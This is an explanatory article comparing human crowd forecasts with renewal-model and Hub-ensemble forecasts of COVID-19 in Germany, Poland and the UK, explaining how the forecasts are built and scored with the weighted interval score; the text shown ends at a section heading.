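# Human crowds against mechanistic models in short-range forecasting, and what the results imply for forecasts of AI capabilities

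## How crowds and mechanistic models make a forecast

Short-range epidemic forecasts estimate how many cases, hospital admissions or deaths a disease will cause over the next few weeks. Most come from computational models, which use past data to assign probabilities to a range of future values. Others come from people who look at the data and state what they expect, and a crowd forecast combines several of these predictions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, research groups collected both kinds of forecast for the same quantities and deadlines, so anyone could compare their accuracy afterwards. Forecasters of AI capabilities face a similar choice between asking people and extending a fitted curve, but they have a much shorter record to check against.

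*Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) asked whether a model adds accuracy beyond the judgement of the people who could build it. The reason for asking was that building and refining a model takes a lot of labour, and the researcher's own opinions shape the result anyway. The study considered only predictive performance, though a model can also be useful because other people can rerun it and it may help explain how a disease spreads. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (2025) counted only three earlier studies that explicitly scored people against models of disease in human populations.

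### Kinds of model

A mechanistic model computes a forecast from assumed causes. For an infectious disease, the main cause is people infecting other people, and CDC's *Infectious disease transmission models* describes two common ways of representing it. A compartmental model divides the population into groups, typically the susceptible, the infected and the recovered or dead, and moves people between them at set rates. An agent-based model simulates each person individually. Agent-based models are more flexible, while compartmental models give a quick first picture when data are scarce.

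A statistical model extends patterns found in past data without modelling their causes. Time-series models such as ARIMA use little more than the history of the series they forecast. Other statistical models use additional inputs. *Chimeric forecasting* (McAndrew, Codi and colleagues, 2022) lists self-reported symptoms, visits to doctors, mobility data and social media among the sources that COVID-19 modellers tried.

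Semi-mechanistic models have a causal core, and the modeller fits the rest to data statistically. In the renewal model described below, the core is the rule that existing infections produce new ones. The model uses the reports to estimate how many people each infected person infects, but it doesn't explain why that number is higher in October than in August.

NFIDD's *Introduction to the spectrum of forecasting models*, slides from a course on infectious-disease forecasting, sorts models by how much mechanism they contain and warns against confusing this with complexity. A basic compartmental model describes how a disease spreads in three short equations, while a large neural network may contain no epidemiology. The sorting is also rough, because some models are neither clearly mechanistic nor clearly statistical. Bosse (2024) notes in his doctoral thesis, *Navigating Uncertainty*, that epidemiologists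 commonly estimate a model statistically while using mechanistic assumptions to constrain its parameters.

*The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy* (Sherratt, Grah and colleagues, 2025) analysed 181,851 predictions from 47 models of COVID-19 in Europe. The raw scores differed between kinds of model. Adjusting for the country, the state of the epidemic and how far ahead each forecast reached removed most of the difference, because some teams had taken on harder targets than others. This is decent evidence against reading much into an unadjusted ranking, but only weak evidence that mechanism makes no difference, since the sample of independent models was small and the adjustment was probably incomplete.

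### Forecast Hubs and ensembles

Comparisons of this size exist because of Forecast Hubs, public projects that collect forecasts of the same quantities from many teams each week. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts from more than 80 computational models. Germany and Poland shared a smaller Hub, which later mostly merged into a European Hub covering 32 countries.

The Hubs asked teams to submit probabilistic forecasts as a fixed set of quantiles. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the value below which the team puts 90% of the probability. The German and Polish Hub asked for 23 quantiles for every target: 0.01, 0.025, every multiple of 0.05 from 0.05 to 0.95, 0.975 and 0.99. These give a median and eleven prediction intervals around it, including the 90% interval, which runs from the 0.05 to the 0.95 quantile. Forecasts were due early in the week and the target weeks ended on Saturdays,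 so forecasts "one to four weeks ahead" were actually 5, 12, 19 and 26 days ahead.

A shared format also makes it easy to combine forecasts into an ensemble. For each quantile level, the Hub takes the mean or median of the values the teams submitted. If three teams put their 0.5 quantile at 110,000, 130,000 and 210,000 cases, the mean is 150,000 and the median is 130,000. One extreme submission can change the mean a lot but barely changes the median. The European Hub switched from the mean to the median in July 2021.

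Combining models helps because nobody knows in advance which one to trust. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* (2026) ran 14 forecasting models on simulated outbreaks and found that each was the best at some point and the worst at another. In *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the European ensemble from different subsets of its models and found that three or four models were enough for most of the gain. They also found no consistent improvement from picking the models with the best recent scores. They advise organisers to collect around four to six models and take the plain median. The ensemble that Bosse and colleagues compared with their crowd in Germany and Poland had five members on average, which is adequate by that standard but not large.

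A Hub ensemble combines forecasts from teams that volunteer, not from models selected as the best available. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) reports that some of the submitted models were originally built for what-if projections and could have been better tailored to short-range forecasting. If a crowd beats a Hub ensemble, it has beaten the models that teams were running during the pandemic. This is useful to know, but it doesn't show that crowds beat models in general.

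### The renewal model, step by step

Bosse and colleagues ran their renewal model with EpiNow2, an open-source software package. It first estimates the reproduction number, Rt, the average number of people whom one person infected at time t will infect. Researchers see only reports that arrive days after the infections, so the software searches for histories of Rt and the resulting infections that would have produced the reported counts. Many histories fit about equally well, and the software keeps a large sample of them.

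Given a value of Rt, the renewal equation supplies the new infections on day t:

$$I_t = R_t \sum_{s \ge 1} w_s \, I_{t-s}$$

Here I is the number of new infections on a given day, and w_s is the share of a person's onward infections that occur s days after that person's own infection. These weights add up to one, and they are small both for people infected yesterday, who are hardly infectious yet, and for people infected a month ago. For example, an unrealistically fast disease might have weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for one, two and three days. If there were 1,000 infections yesterday, 900 the day before and 800 the day before that, the weighted sum is 200 + 450 + 240 = 890. With an Rt of 1.2, the model gives 1,068 new infections today. Tomorrow's calculation includes the 1,068, and each later day is calculated the same way.

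To forecast, the model needs future values of Rt. Bosse and colleagues held Rt constant at its latest estimate, which roughly means continuing the current exponential trend. The equation also allows Rt to change, but a forecaster who wants to include a fall in Rt has to specify when it happens and how large it is. Holding Rt constant avoids having to guess. *Semi-Mechanistic Bayesian modeling of COVID-19 with Renewal Processes* (2020) presents a wider framework of the same family, which its developers had used to estimate how far lockdowns slowed the European epidemics.

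The remaining step turns infections into reports. Some people infected today will appear in the statistics in four days, some in ten, and the model spreads each day's infections over later days accordingly:

$$C_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} d_k \, I_{t-k}$$

C is the expected number of reports on day t, and d_k is the probability that an infection leads to a report k days later. The model then applies a day-of-the-week effect, because offices report unevenly through the week, and adds random scatter. Repeating these steps for every sampled history of Rt produces a spread of possible futures, which gives the 23 quantiles. The same procedure forecast deaths from past deaths alone. A separate "convolution model" forecast deaths from reported cases, and is covered in the discussion of why deaths may suit models better.

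A simplified case shows how much a forecast depends on the assumption that Rt stays constant. Suppose a country has 100,000 cases a week and an Rt of 1.2, every infection happens exactly five days after the one that caused it, and reports appear without delay. Cases then multiply by 1.2 every five days, so they multiply by 1.2 to the power 7/5, or about 1.29, every week. If the government brings in restrictions at the end of the first week and Rt drops at once to 0.9, the weekly factor becomes 0.9 to the power 7/5, or about 0.86.

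| Weeks ahead | Cases if Rt stays at 1.2 | Cases if Rt falls to 0.9 after week one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 129,000 | 129,000 |
| 2 | 167,000 | 111,000 |
| 3 | 215,000 | 96,000 |
| 4 | 278,000 | 83,000 |

The forecast is exactly right at one week but more than three times too high at four weeks. The only error in the calculation was the assumption that nothing would change.

Small errors in the estimate of Rt grow the same way. The country would have about 171,000 cases in the fourth week if the true Rt were 1.1, and about 435,000 if it were 1.3. If a renewal forecast accounts for this uncertainty, its range therefore widens quickly with each week ahead, and more upwards than downwards.

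Forecasting is harder in practice than in the example because reports lag infections. In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, a follow-up to the German and Polish study, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2024) treated estimates of Rt for at least the last two weeks before each forecast as uncertain, because many infections from those weeks were not yet in the statistics. A renewal model can therefore keep forecasting growth for some time after growth has stopped.

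Epidemiologists distinguish a forecast, which predicts what will happen, from a projection, which describes what would happen under stated conditions, such as present conditions persisting. The 278,000 figure is correct as a projection, and a minister deciding whether to impose restrictions might well prefer it to a forecast that already assumes she will. However, the Hubs scored the submissions they received as forecasts.

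### A crowd forecast, step by step

Bosse and colleagues built a web application to collect the crowd's forecasts. It showed participants a chart of past weekly counts with a default forecast for the next four weeks. The default repeated the last observed value, with a log-normal distribution around it, which is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, never goes below zero and has a longer upper tail. Its width came from the standard deviation of the last four weekly changes in the logarithm of the count. If the last count was 100,000 and that standard deviation was 0.15, the default 90% interval ran from about 78,000 to 128,000 in each of the four weeks.

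So the participant started from a forecast of no change, much like the naive baseline against which the European Hub checked its models, whereas the renewal model starts from continued growth. The width of the default forecast depended on how irregular the recent changes were rather than their size. In an epidemic growing by exactly 29% every week, the standard deviation would be zero, and the default would be a flat line with no uncertainty.

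The participant then adjusted the median and the width for each week by dragging them on the chart or typing numbers. The application also offered background data, such as the number of tests, and a logarithmic view on which steady exponential growth looks like a straight line. In the earlier example of 100,000 cases, a participant might think that growth will continue for a while but that restrictions are likely. She could set the week-four median at 150,000 and widen the curve until its 90% interval runs from 75,000 to 300,000. Those two choices fix the whole distribution, so the software can calculate all 23 quantiles, such as 199,000 at the 0.75 level, without her having to think about most of them.

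Bosse and colleagues combined participants' forecasts the way a Hub combines models into an ensemble. For Germany and Poland, they took the unweighted mean at each quantile level. For the UK, they switched to the median, based on the Hubs' experience. In both cases they first removed obvious mistakes, such as a forecast of zero everywhere.

When forecasts are combined by averaging quantiles, disagreement between people need not make the combined forecast any wider. Suppose one participant is sure that restrictions are coming and gives a median of 80,000, with a 90% interval from 73,000 to 88,000. Another is sure that they are not and gives a median of 280,000, with a 90% interval from 255,000 to 308,000. Averaging their quantiles gives a median of 180,000 and a 90% interval from about 164,000 to 198,000. This interval excludes the values that either participant expects, and it is about as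 narrow relative to its median as each of theirs. Averaging the probabilities instead would have kept two separate peaks. The problem is milder with many participants whose views vary gradually, but the crowds in these studies were often small.

Public forecasting platforms collect judgements differently. McAndrew and colleagues used two of them, Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, to ask monthly questions about COVID-19 in the United States. On Metaculus, a participant starts with a single logistic distribution, another bell-shaped curve, and moves three markers to set its median and its 25th and 75th percentiles. She can add up to four more curves and give each a weight. If she thinks the outcome will be near either 83,000 or 278,000, she can therefore put a hump near each figure. In the application built by Bosse and colleagues, which takes one median and one width per week, she would have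 had to cover both figures with a single broad curve, which might peak where she thinks the outcome is least likely.

Good Judgment Open divides the possible outcomes into intervals instead of using curves, and participants assign each interval a probability with a slider until the total is one. The resulting distribution can take any shape, but the width of the intervals limits its detail. McAndrew and colleagues had to convert the answers from both platforms into the US Hub's format, which has 7 quantiles for cases and 23 for deaths. Finding a 0.975 quantile from a handful of intervals requires an assumption about how probability is spread within the highest one, so even these crowd forecasts involve a little modelling.

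The platforms also differ from the web application in timing. Their questions stayed open for about ten days, and people could revise their answers during that time. Forecasters who answered a question saw a chart of the current consensus, so their revisions were not fully independent of other people's forecasts.

### Where judgement and modelling overlap

Crowd forecasting and mechanistic modeling overlap, since each involves both people and machines.

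People choose a model's structure, data and assumed delays, and they commonly adjust the model when its output seems implausible. Bosse and colleagues tried to keep such adjustments to a minimum. They did not correct their models' forecasts by hand or refine the models in light of past scores. However, on 9 November 2020, four weeks into the study, they changed the renewal model to hold Rt constant from the forecast date rather than from two weeks before it, which they found gave a steadier estimate. The change was sensible, but it relied on human judgement about what a good estimate looks like. Teams that did not try to limit their interventions presumably made more of them.

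The human participants could consult anything they liked, including computational models. The Hubs published their ensembles as charts, so a forecaster could start from a recent ensemble and adjust it slightly. In the UK study, Bosse and colleagues call it "misleading" to present the choice between people and models as binary, and they point out that a person who extends the current trend or starts from a base rate is already using a simple model. In his thesis, Bosse goes further and counts a forecaster's mental picture of how the world works as a model in the broad sense. Many of the participants in Germany and Poland were also professional modellers, because most of the recruiting took place inside an epidemic-modelling centre in London.

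Bosse and colleagues submitted their crowd forecasts to the same Hubs that collected the model forecasts, so a Hub's ensemble could include the crowd it was being compared with. For Germany and Poland, they recalculated the Hub ensemble without their own contributions before making the comparison. For the UK, they used the official European ensemble, which included their combined crowd forecast as one of its nine or ten members. That probably pulled the two scores somewhat closer together.

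The studies compare people who may have looked at models with models that people have shaped. The two differ in who decides the final numbers, so the studies can't measure human judgment and mechanistic modeling separately. A crowd may win by correcting a model's forecast. If the models win, the calculation may capture something that people fail to reproduce by eye, even with the output in front of them.

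The UK study also tried dividing the work between participants and a model. Alongside the usual page, participants could open a second one to forecast Rt instead of cases. It showed the EpiNow2 estimate as the default, and the participant adjusted six weekly values, two for the recent past, where the data were still incomplete, and four for the future. The software drew 1,000 samples from these distributions, filled in the days between the weekly values and ran the renewal equation forward. In the example of the 100,000 cases, a participant who had heard about the restrictions would enter 1.2 for the first week and 0.9 for the other three, and the equation would return 83,000 without her having to calculate the compound decline herself. She could preview the cases that her Rt implied before submitting. The developers ran out of time to build a preview for deaths, so participants had to submit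 those forecasts without seeing them first.

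## How forecasts are scored, and why the winner can depend on the scale

A probabilistic forecast is hard to grade because there is only one outcome to compare it with. If a team gives a 90% interval of 800 to 1,200 cases and the count is 1,300, the interval missed, but 90% intervals should miss one time in ten. A useful score has to reward narrow intervals while penalising those that are narrower than the forecaster's knowledge justifies.

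### The weighted interval score

Most epidemic forecasters use the weighted interval score (WIS), which *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, calls the de facto standard in the field. It builds on the interval score, which grades a single prediction interval. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, define it as

$$IS_\alpha(F,y) = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}(y<l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}(y>u)$$

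Here F is the forecast, y is the outcome, and l and u are the lower and upper ends of the interval. α is the probability that the forecaster leaves outside the interval, which is 0.1 for a 90% interval. The symbol **1** equals one if the condition in its brackets holds and zero otherwise, so at most one of the two penalties applies. Lower scores are better.

The interval of 800 to 1,200 receives a penalty of 400 for its width. The outcome of 1,300 lies 100 above it and 2/α is 20, so the miss adds 20 × 100, for a total score of 2,400. An interval of 600 to 1,500 would have scored 900, all of it for width. If the outcome had been 1,000, the narrow interval would have scored 400 and the wide one 900. The narrow interval therefore scores 500 better when the outcome is 1,000 and 1,500 worse when it is 1,300. If those were the only two possibilities, it would have the better average score only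 if 1,300 came up less than a quarter of the time.

The factor of 20 also gives a forecaster the best expected score when she reports the interval she believes. Suppose she considers raising the upper end of her 90% interval by one case. This adds one point to her penalty for certain and removes 20 points if the outcome is higher still. Raising the end therefore improves her expected score as long as she believes the chance of a higher outcome is above one in 20. She should stop when that chance reaches 5%, which is where the upper end of a 90% interval belongs. The same reasoning applies to the lower end.

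Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster can't expect a better score from any forecast other than her real belief. If every other forecast has a worse expected score, the rule is strictly proper. An evaluator can easily lose this property by accident, for example by taking the logarithm of the finished scores. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*. They drew outcomes from a distribution with a spread of 1, and a forecast with a spread of 0.9 got the best expected result, so a slightly overconfident forecaster would have beaten an honest one.

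The WIS combines the interval scores for several intervals with the error of the median:

$$WIS(F,y) = \frac{1}{K+\frac{1}{2}}\left(w_0\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, IS_{\alpha_k}(F,y)\right)$$

K is the number of intervals (11 in the Hubs' usual format), m is the median, and α_k is the value of α for interval k. The weights are normally w_0 = 1/2 and w_k = α_k/2. Each w_k cancels the factor 2/α, so each case by which the outcome falls outside an interval adds one point to the sum, regardless of the interval's level. A 90% interval adds 5% of its width, and a 10% interval adds 45%.

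Suppose both teams in the example gave a median of 1,000 and no other intervals, so K is 1. If the outcome is 1,300, the narrow team's WIS is (150 + 120)/1.5 = 180 cases and the wide team's is (150 + 45)/1.5 = 130 cases. If a forecaster puts all the probability on one number, the WIS is the distance between that number and the outcome.

The WIS also splits into three parts: the width of the intervals, a penalty for over-prediction when the outcome is lower than forecast, and a penalty for under-prediction when it is higher. The narrow team's 180 is 13 for width plus 167 for under-prediction, and the wide team's 130 is 30 for width plus 100 for under-prediction. Compared with the wide team, the narrow team therefore had 17 fewer points for width but 67 more for under-prediction.

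### Relative WIS, coverage and bias

A WIS of 180 would be excellent in a week with 100,000 cases and poor in a week with 500. Researchers therefore often report a relative WIS, which is a forecaster's average WIS divided by a reference forecaster's average WIS on the same targets. With the wide team as the reference, the narrow team's relative WIS is 180/130, or 1.38. A value below 1 means only that the forecaster scored better than the reference, which may itself be poor.

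When teams skip some weeks, a simple ratio of average scores can favor those that skipped hard weeks. Hub evaluations therefore often compare models in pairs. For each pair, the evaluator uses only the targets that both models forecast and divides one average score by the other. A model's relative skill is the geometric mean of all its ratios, so a model with two rivals that scores twice as badly as one and twice as well as the other gets a 1.

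Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. If the 90% intervals contain far fewer than 90% of outcomes, the forecaster is overconfident, and if they contain nearly all of them, the intervals are wider than necessary. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual goal as making forecasts as narrow as possible while keeping them calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often things happen. Coverage can't rank forecasters by itself, because someone who gives a uselessly wide interval in nine weeks and a far too narrow one in the tenth will still have a coverage of 90%.

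Bias measures whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low. It is roughly the forecast probability above the outcome minus the probability below it, so it runs from −1, when the whole forecast was too low, to 1, when the whole forecast was too high. An outcome at the forecast's 0.75 quantile gives a bias of −0.5.

Unlike bias, the over-prediction part of the WIS depends on how many cases the forecast was off by. A forecaster who is slightly too low in most weeks and far too high in one can therefore have a negative average bias and a large over-prediction penalty. For cases in Germany and Poland, Bosse and colleagues found no systematic bias in the Hub ensemble, but over-prediction still added more to its WIS than under-prediction did.

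### Natural and logarithmic scales

On the natural scale, where evaluators score the counts themselves, missing by 1,000 cases costs the same whether there were 2,000 cases or 200,000. The alternative is to take the natural logarithm of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring them. This keeps the score proper, but it can change who wins. Suppose that two forecasters give single numbers for two weeks in which the outcomes are 1,000 and 10,000:

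| Forecaster | Forecast for 1,000 | Forecast for 10,000 | Total absolute error | Total log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 11,000 | 1,500 | 0.79 |
| B | 900 | 12,000 | 2,100 | 0.29 |

A wins on the natural scale because B missed the larger outcome by 2,000. B wins on the log scale because A was too low by a factor of two in the smaller week, a log error of 0.69. B's miss of 2,000 was only 20% of the outcome, a log error of 0.18.

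A log error is approximately a relative error when the forecast is fairly close. It also measures the error in the growth rate. If cases start at y₀ and grow at an average rate r, they reach y₀eʳᵗ after time t, so the log error is t times the error in r. In the earlier example, a forecaster who missed the restrictions predicted 278,000 cases in the fourth week instead of 83,000. Her log error is 1.21, so she overestimated the average growth rate over the four weeks by about 0.30 a week.

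On the natural scale, overestimating a growth rate produces a larger error than underestimating it by the same amount. Suppose cases stay at 100,000 for four weeks while one forecaster expects a growth rate of 0.2 a week and another expects −0.2. The first predicts about 223,000 cases and misses by 123,000, while the second predicts about 45,000 and misses by 55,000. On the log scale, both have an error of 0.8, because they misjudged the growth rate by the same amount.

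Bosse and colleagues tested how much the scale matters using forecasts from seven models in the European Hub, made between March 2021 and December 2022. Changing the scale mostly preserved the models' ranking on a single target, but considerably changed their ranking by average score. Forecasts of further growth as German cases peaked in May 2022 scored badly on the natural scale. The log scale gave more weight to July 2021, when forecasters missed the start of a rise from low numbers. One model that tended to overshoot did better on the log scale, while the Hub's simple baseline did worse because its intervals often reached down to zero. The Hub ensemble ranked first on both scales, but in the UK study by Bosse and colleagues, the ranking changed with the scale.

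Bracher and colleagues defend the natural scale, arguing that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 people die should be penalized more than forecasting two when four die. The natural scale suits decisions about beds or staff, where the size of the shortage matters. The log scale is better suited to deciding whether an outbreak is taking off, because a health agency has to notice growth while the numbers are still small. Bosse and colleagues make no assumption about what policymakers want, and recommend asking them and looking at both scales. I think comparisons of crowds and models should also be read on both scales, because a finding that the crowd beat the models is incomplete without the scale used.

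The log scale handles small counts poorly. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so evaluators usually add one to every number first. Even then, forecasting zero deaths when three people die gives a log error of 1.39, which is larger than the error from forecasting 278,000 cases when 83,000 occur. Adding a larger number reduces the problem but makes the score behave more like one on the natural scale.

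The logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, avoids the choice of scale. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) proves that the difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores stays the same under any smooth transformation of the quantity. Under the continuous ranked probability score, which the WIS approximates, such a transformation can change which forecaster scores better. However, the Hubs collect only quantiles, so when an outcome falls beyond a team's outermost quantile, an evaluator can't tell how much probability the team gave it. Across more than 50 US states and territories, this would happen about once a week even to a perfectly calibrated model.

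### Where comparisons go wrong

A single peak can determine which forecaster has the better average score. Suppose a crowd scores 100 in each of nine weeks while a model scores 150, and at the peak in the tenth week the crowd scores 2,000 and the model 1,000. The crowd was better in nine weeks out of ten, but its relative WIS is 1.23. In Germany and Poland, Bosse and colleagues found that a few very large scores heavily influenced every method's average. Dropping such weeks would be a mistake, since avoiding very large errors is part of forecasting well, but showing the weekly scores next to the average helps.

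The number of forecasts can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. McAndrew and colleagues collected more than 3,000 original and revised human predictions, but these came from six monthly surveys, all conducted while US cases and deaths were falling. The study can't show how well the same crowd would have forecast rising cases and deaths.

Weekly forecasts have a similar problem because one missed turning point can spoil several in a row. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025), a paper on weather models, estimates the effective number of independent comparisons as

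$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

where N is the number of forecast dates and r is the correlation between the score differences on successive dates. The German and Polish study ran for 21 weeks. If r were 0.5, those weeks would be worth only seven independent ones.

*Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026) describes the Diebold–Mariano test as the standard way to check whether two forecasters' average scores differ by more than chance. The test can allow for correlation over time, but Bracher and colleagues note that it has no widely accepted extension to several locations at once. This matters because countries in the same epidemic wave are not independent trials. *Planetary Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on disease forecasting, combines the test with a bootstrap that resamples three-month blocks to keep neighbouring months together.

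Comparing an ensemble with a single model confounds the forecasters' skill with the benefit of averaging. If the outcome is 1,000 and two people forecast 700 and 1,200, they miss by 300 and 200, but their average of 950 misses by only 50. A model that forecasts 1,150 is closer than either person but further off than their average. In Germany and Poland, Bosse and colleagues typically averaged the forecasts of about six people and compared the result with one renewal model. They acknowledge that averaging probably explains part of the crowd's advantage over that model. Their comparison with the Hub ensemble is fairer because both sides benefit from averaging.

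### Yes-or-no questions

Some forecasting questions have only two possible answers, such as whether weekly cases will exceed 100,000 by a given date. The Brier score for such a question is

$$BS = (p-o)^2$$

where p is the stated probability of a yes, and o is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it is no. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 after a yes and 0.49 after a no. Lower is better, and always saying 50% earns 0.25. Some tournaments add up the squared errors for both answers, which doubles every score.

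The Brier score is proper as well. Someone who believes that a yes is 70% likely expects to score 0.21 if she says so. If she exaggerates and says 90%, she expects 0.25, the same as if she had said 50%.

The choice between natural and log scales makes no difference here, because cases exceed 100,000 exactly when their logarithm exceeds the logarithm of 100,000. The choice of threshold does matter. With a threshold of 100,000, outcomes of 99,000 and 10,000 both count as a no, so a forecaster who expected 101,000 gets no credit for being close if the outcome is 99,000.

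## Germany and Poland, 2020–21: the crowd ahead on cases, models ahead on deaths

Bosse and colleagues submitted forecasts of national COVID-19 cases and deaths in Germany and Poland every week for 21 weeks, from 12 October 2020, at the start of the second wave, to 1 March 2021. Each week they forecast one to four weeks ahead, once with the crowd and once with the renewal model. This produced 42 crowd forecasts of cases at each horizon. They scored all the forecasts with the WIS on the natural scale.

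### Who was forecasting

Thirty-two people took part, 17 of whom described themselves as experts in forecasting or epidemiology. Each crowd forecast drew on two to ten of them, with a median of six. Most participants submitted only once. Only two people, both authors of the paper, contributed every week, and they made up about a third of the crowd in a typical week.

Participants could submit forecasts until noon on Tuesday, but the organisers asked them to use only information available by Monday night, the Hub's data cut-off. Most lived in the UK and may not have followed events in Germany or Poland closely. From 26 November, participants could see past forecasts and scores in the organisers' weekly reports.

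Bosse and colleagues compared the crowd with three computational forecasts: the renewal model, the convolution model and the Hub ensemble. The convolution model, which forecast deaths from reported cases, was added late, and a software bug spoiled its first forecast, on 7 December. They therefore scored all death forecasts only from 14 December, so that the comparison covered the same dates for each. This left 12 weeks, or 24 forecasts at each horizon.

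The Hub ensemble combined, on average, five models from other teams, some mechanistic and some closer to plain statistics. The table gives each forecaster's WIS relative to this ensemble.

| Weeks ahead | Cases: crowd | Cases: renewal | Deaths: crowd | Deaths: renewal | Deaths: convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.20 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.40 | 1.26 | 1.79 | 1.22 |
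| 3 | 0.81 | 1.51 | 1.30 | 2.27 | 1.70 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 1.64 | 1.17 | 2.26 | 1.80 |

### Cases

The crowd had the best average score on cases at every horizon. Bosse and colleagues concentrate on forecasts two weeks ahead, because earlier work had found that case forecasts were poor beyond that. At two weeks, the average WIS was 16,200 for the crowd, 18,300 for the Hub ensemble and 25,600 for the renewal model. The crowd's median forecast missed the outcome by 23,300 cases on average, against 26,800 for the Hub ensemble.

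The crowd won mainly by making fewer very large errors. At two weeks, its WIS included about 2,500 fewer points for width than the Hub ensemble's and 1,800 fewer for over-prediction, but 2,100 more for under-prediction. At four weeks, most of the difference came from over-prediction, which added 17,600 points to the crowd's score, 31,300 to the Hub ensemble's and 63,200 to the renewal model's. The crowd's scores also varied less from forecast to forecast than the ensemble's, and the renewal model's varied most.

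The crowd's 30% lead at four weeks is the largest in the table, but the ensemble was weak at that horizon. The Hub's organisers evaluated the first ten weeks in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* and found that models improved on a simple baseline for cases only at the shorter horizons. The crowd's median forecast four weeks ahead was still off by an average of 54,800 cases a week.

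Results also differed by country. Relative to the Hub ensemble, the crowd did noticeably better in Germany than in Poland, while the renewal model did better in Poland. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* gives separate scores for the autumn, in which the official ensemble includes both the crowd and the renewal model:

| Cases, autumn 2020 | Crowd | Renewal model | Official Hub ensemble |
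|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1 week ahead | 8,781 | 7,932 | 8,094 |
| Germany, 2 weeks ahead | 22,157 | 27,293 | 25,017 |
| Poland, 1 week ahead | 9,574 | 7,041 | 8,862 |
| Poland, 2 weeks ahead | 24,980 | 25,308 | 24,620 |

One week ahead, the renewal model beat the crowd in both countries that autumn. Two weeks ahead, the crowd was clearly better in Germany and about level with the model in Poland. One individual model, from research institutes in Frankfurt and Jülich, beat the crowd on German cases at both horizons, scoring 5,709 at one week and 21,058 at two. Nobody could have known in October to pick it, but its scores show that a model could match the crowd in the country where the crowd did best.

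### The German peak of November 2020

German cases rose quickly through October. On 19 October, forecasts from the models in the Hub ranged from a return to the lower numbers of previous weeks to continued exponential growth. The crowd's and the Hub ensemble's forecasts were both too low all month. The renewal model did better while the trend held.

Germany then brought in a partial lockdown. Bosse and colleagues date the announcement to 2 November, but the news report they cite is from 28 October, so anyone forecasting on Monday 2 November could already have known about it. In the week ending 7 November, cases rose more slowly than almost every model had forecast. On 11 November, Germany also adopted stricter criteria for who should get a test.

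The change in testing made the turn in cases harder to interpret. According to *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, it was unclear at the time how far laboratories had reached capacity. On 18 November, the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, cautioned that the figures for 9 to 15 November were only partly comparable with earlier weeks. Some of the flattening in reported cases, which forecasters had to predict, may therefore have come from less testing rather than fewer infections.

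Nobody predicted the peak, and every method overshot it. The renewal model overshot most because it extended the earlier growth without slowing it. Until the change of 9 November, it also used a two-week-old reproduction number, which may have made the overshoot worse if transmission was already slowing.

The crowd was the quickest to adjust to the new trend, and the Hub ensemble was the slowest. Bosse and colleagues suggest that participants may have known about the lockdown and the new testing rules. This is plausible but only a guess from the timing, since Bosse acknowledges in his thesis that he did not study the forecasters' reasoning. The crowd's forecasts had also been too low in October, so part of its smaller overshoot could reflect a general reluctance to forecast steep growth. That reluctance would worsen its forecasts while cases were rising but improve them near the peak, even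 if participants could not tell when the peak would come.

In Poland, the crowd was again the quickest to adjust when cases turned in November. The renewal model made fewer very large errors there and stayed closer to the other forecasts.

German cases began to rise again in December, and every method's forecasts were too low. The renewal model followed the growth slightly better than the others, then overshot again when reported cases fell over Christmas. In January, its forecasts swung from far too low to far too high. The model used daily data, so irregular holiday reporting could affect it even where weekly totals were less disturbed.

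### Deaths

The Hub ensemble had the best score on deaths at every horizon. Two weeks ahead, its average WIS was 292, compared with 357 for the convolution model, 368 for the crowd and 524 for the renewal model.

In forecasting deaths, the crowd therefore lost to a combination of other teams' models, but at three and four weeks ahead it beat both models built by the study's own researchers. It beat one of them, the renewal model, at every horizon. The other, the convolution model, was ahead of the crowd by 4% at one week and 3% at two, but well behind it at three and four weeks, where it increasingly had to rely on the renewal model's forecasts of cases.

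The crowd lost to the Hub ensemble because it over-predicted more. Two weeks ahead, the crowd received 160 penalty points for forecasts that were too high, and the ensemble received 52. This difference of 108 is larger than the total gap of 76 between them because the crowd received slightly fewer points for the width of its forecast ranges and for under-prediction.

Some of that over-prediction dates from January. Early in the month, all the methods forecast a fall in German deaths two to three weeks before it came. An unexpected dip in reported deaths in December probably caused the renewal model's error, and missing case reports around Christmas may have caused the others. When deaths did not fall, the crowd and the renewal model over-corrected and forecast too many deaths for the following weeks. The Hub ensemble captured the decline well when it came at the end of January, and the convolution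 model did nearly as well.

The ensemble also did better at the December peak in Polish deaths, which it predicted on time or even early, while the crowd and the renewal model missed it. The renewal model, however, correctly forecast another rise in deaths in mid-January. Bosse and colleagues think it may have detected this rise from daily death reports, since it used no case data.

### The crowd's overconfidence

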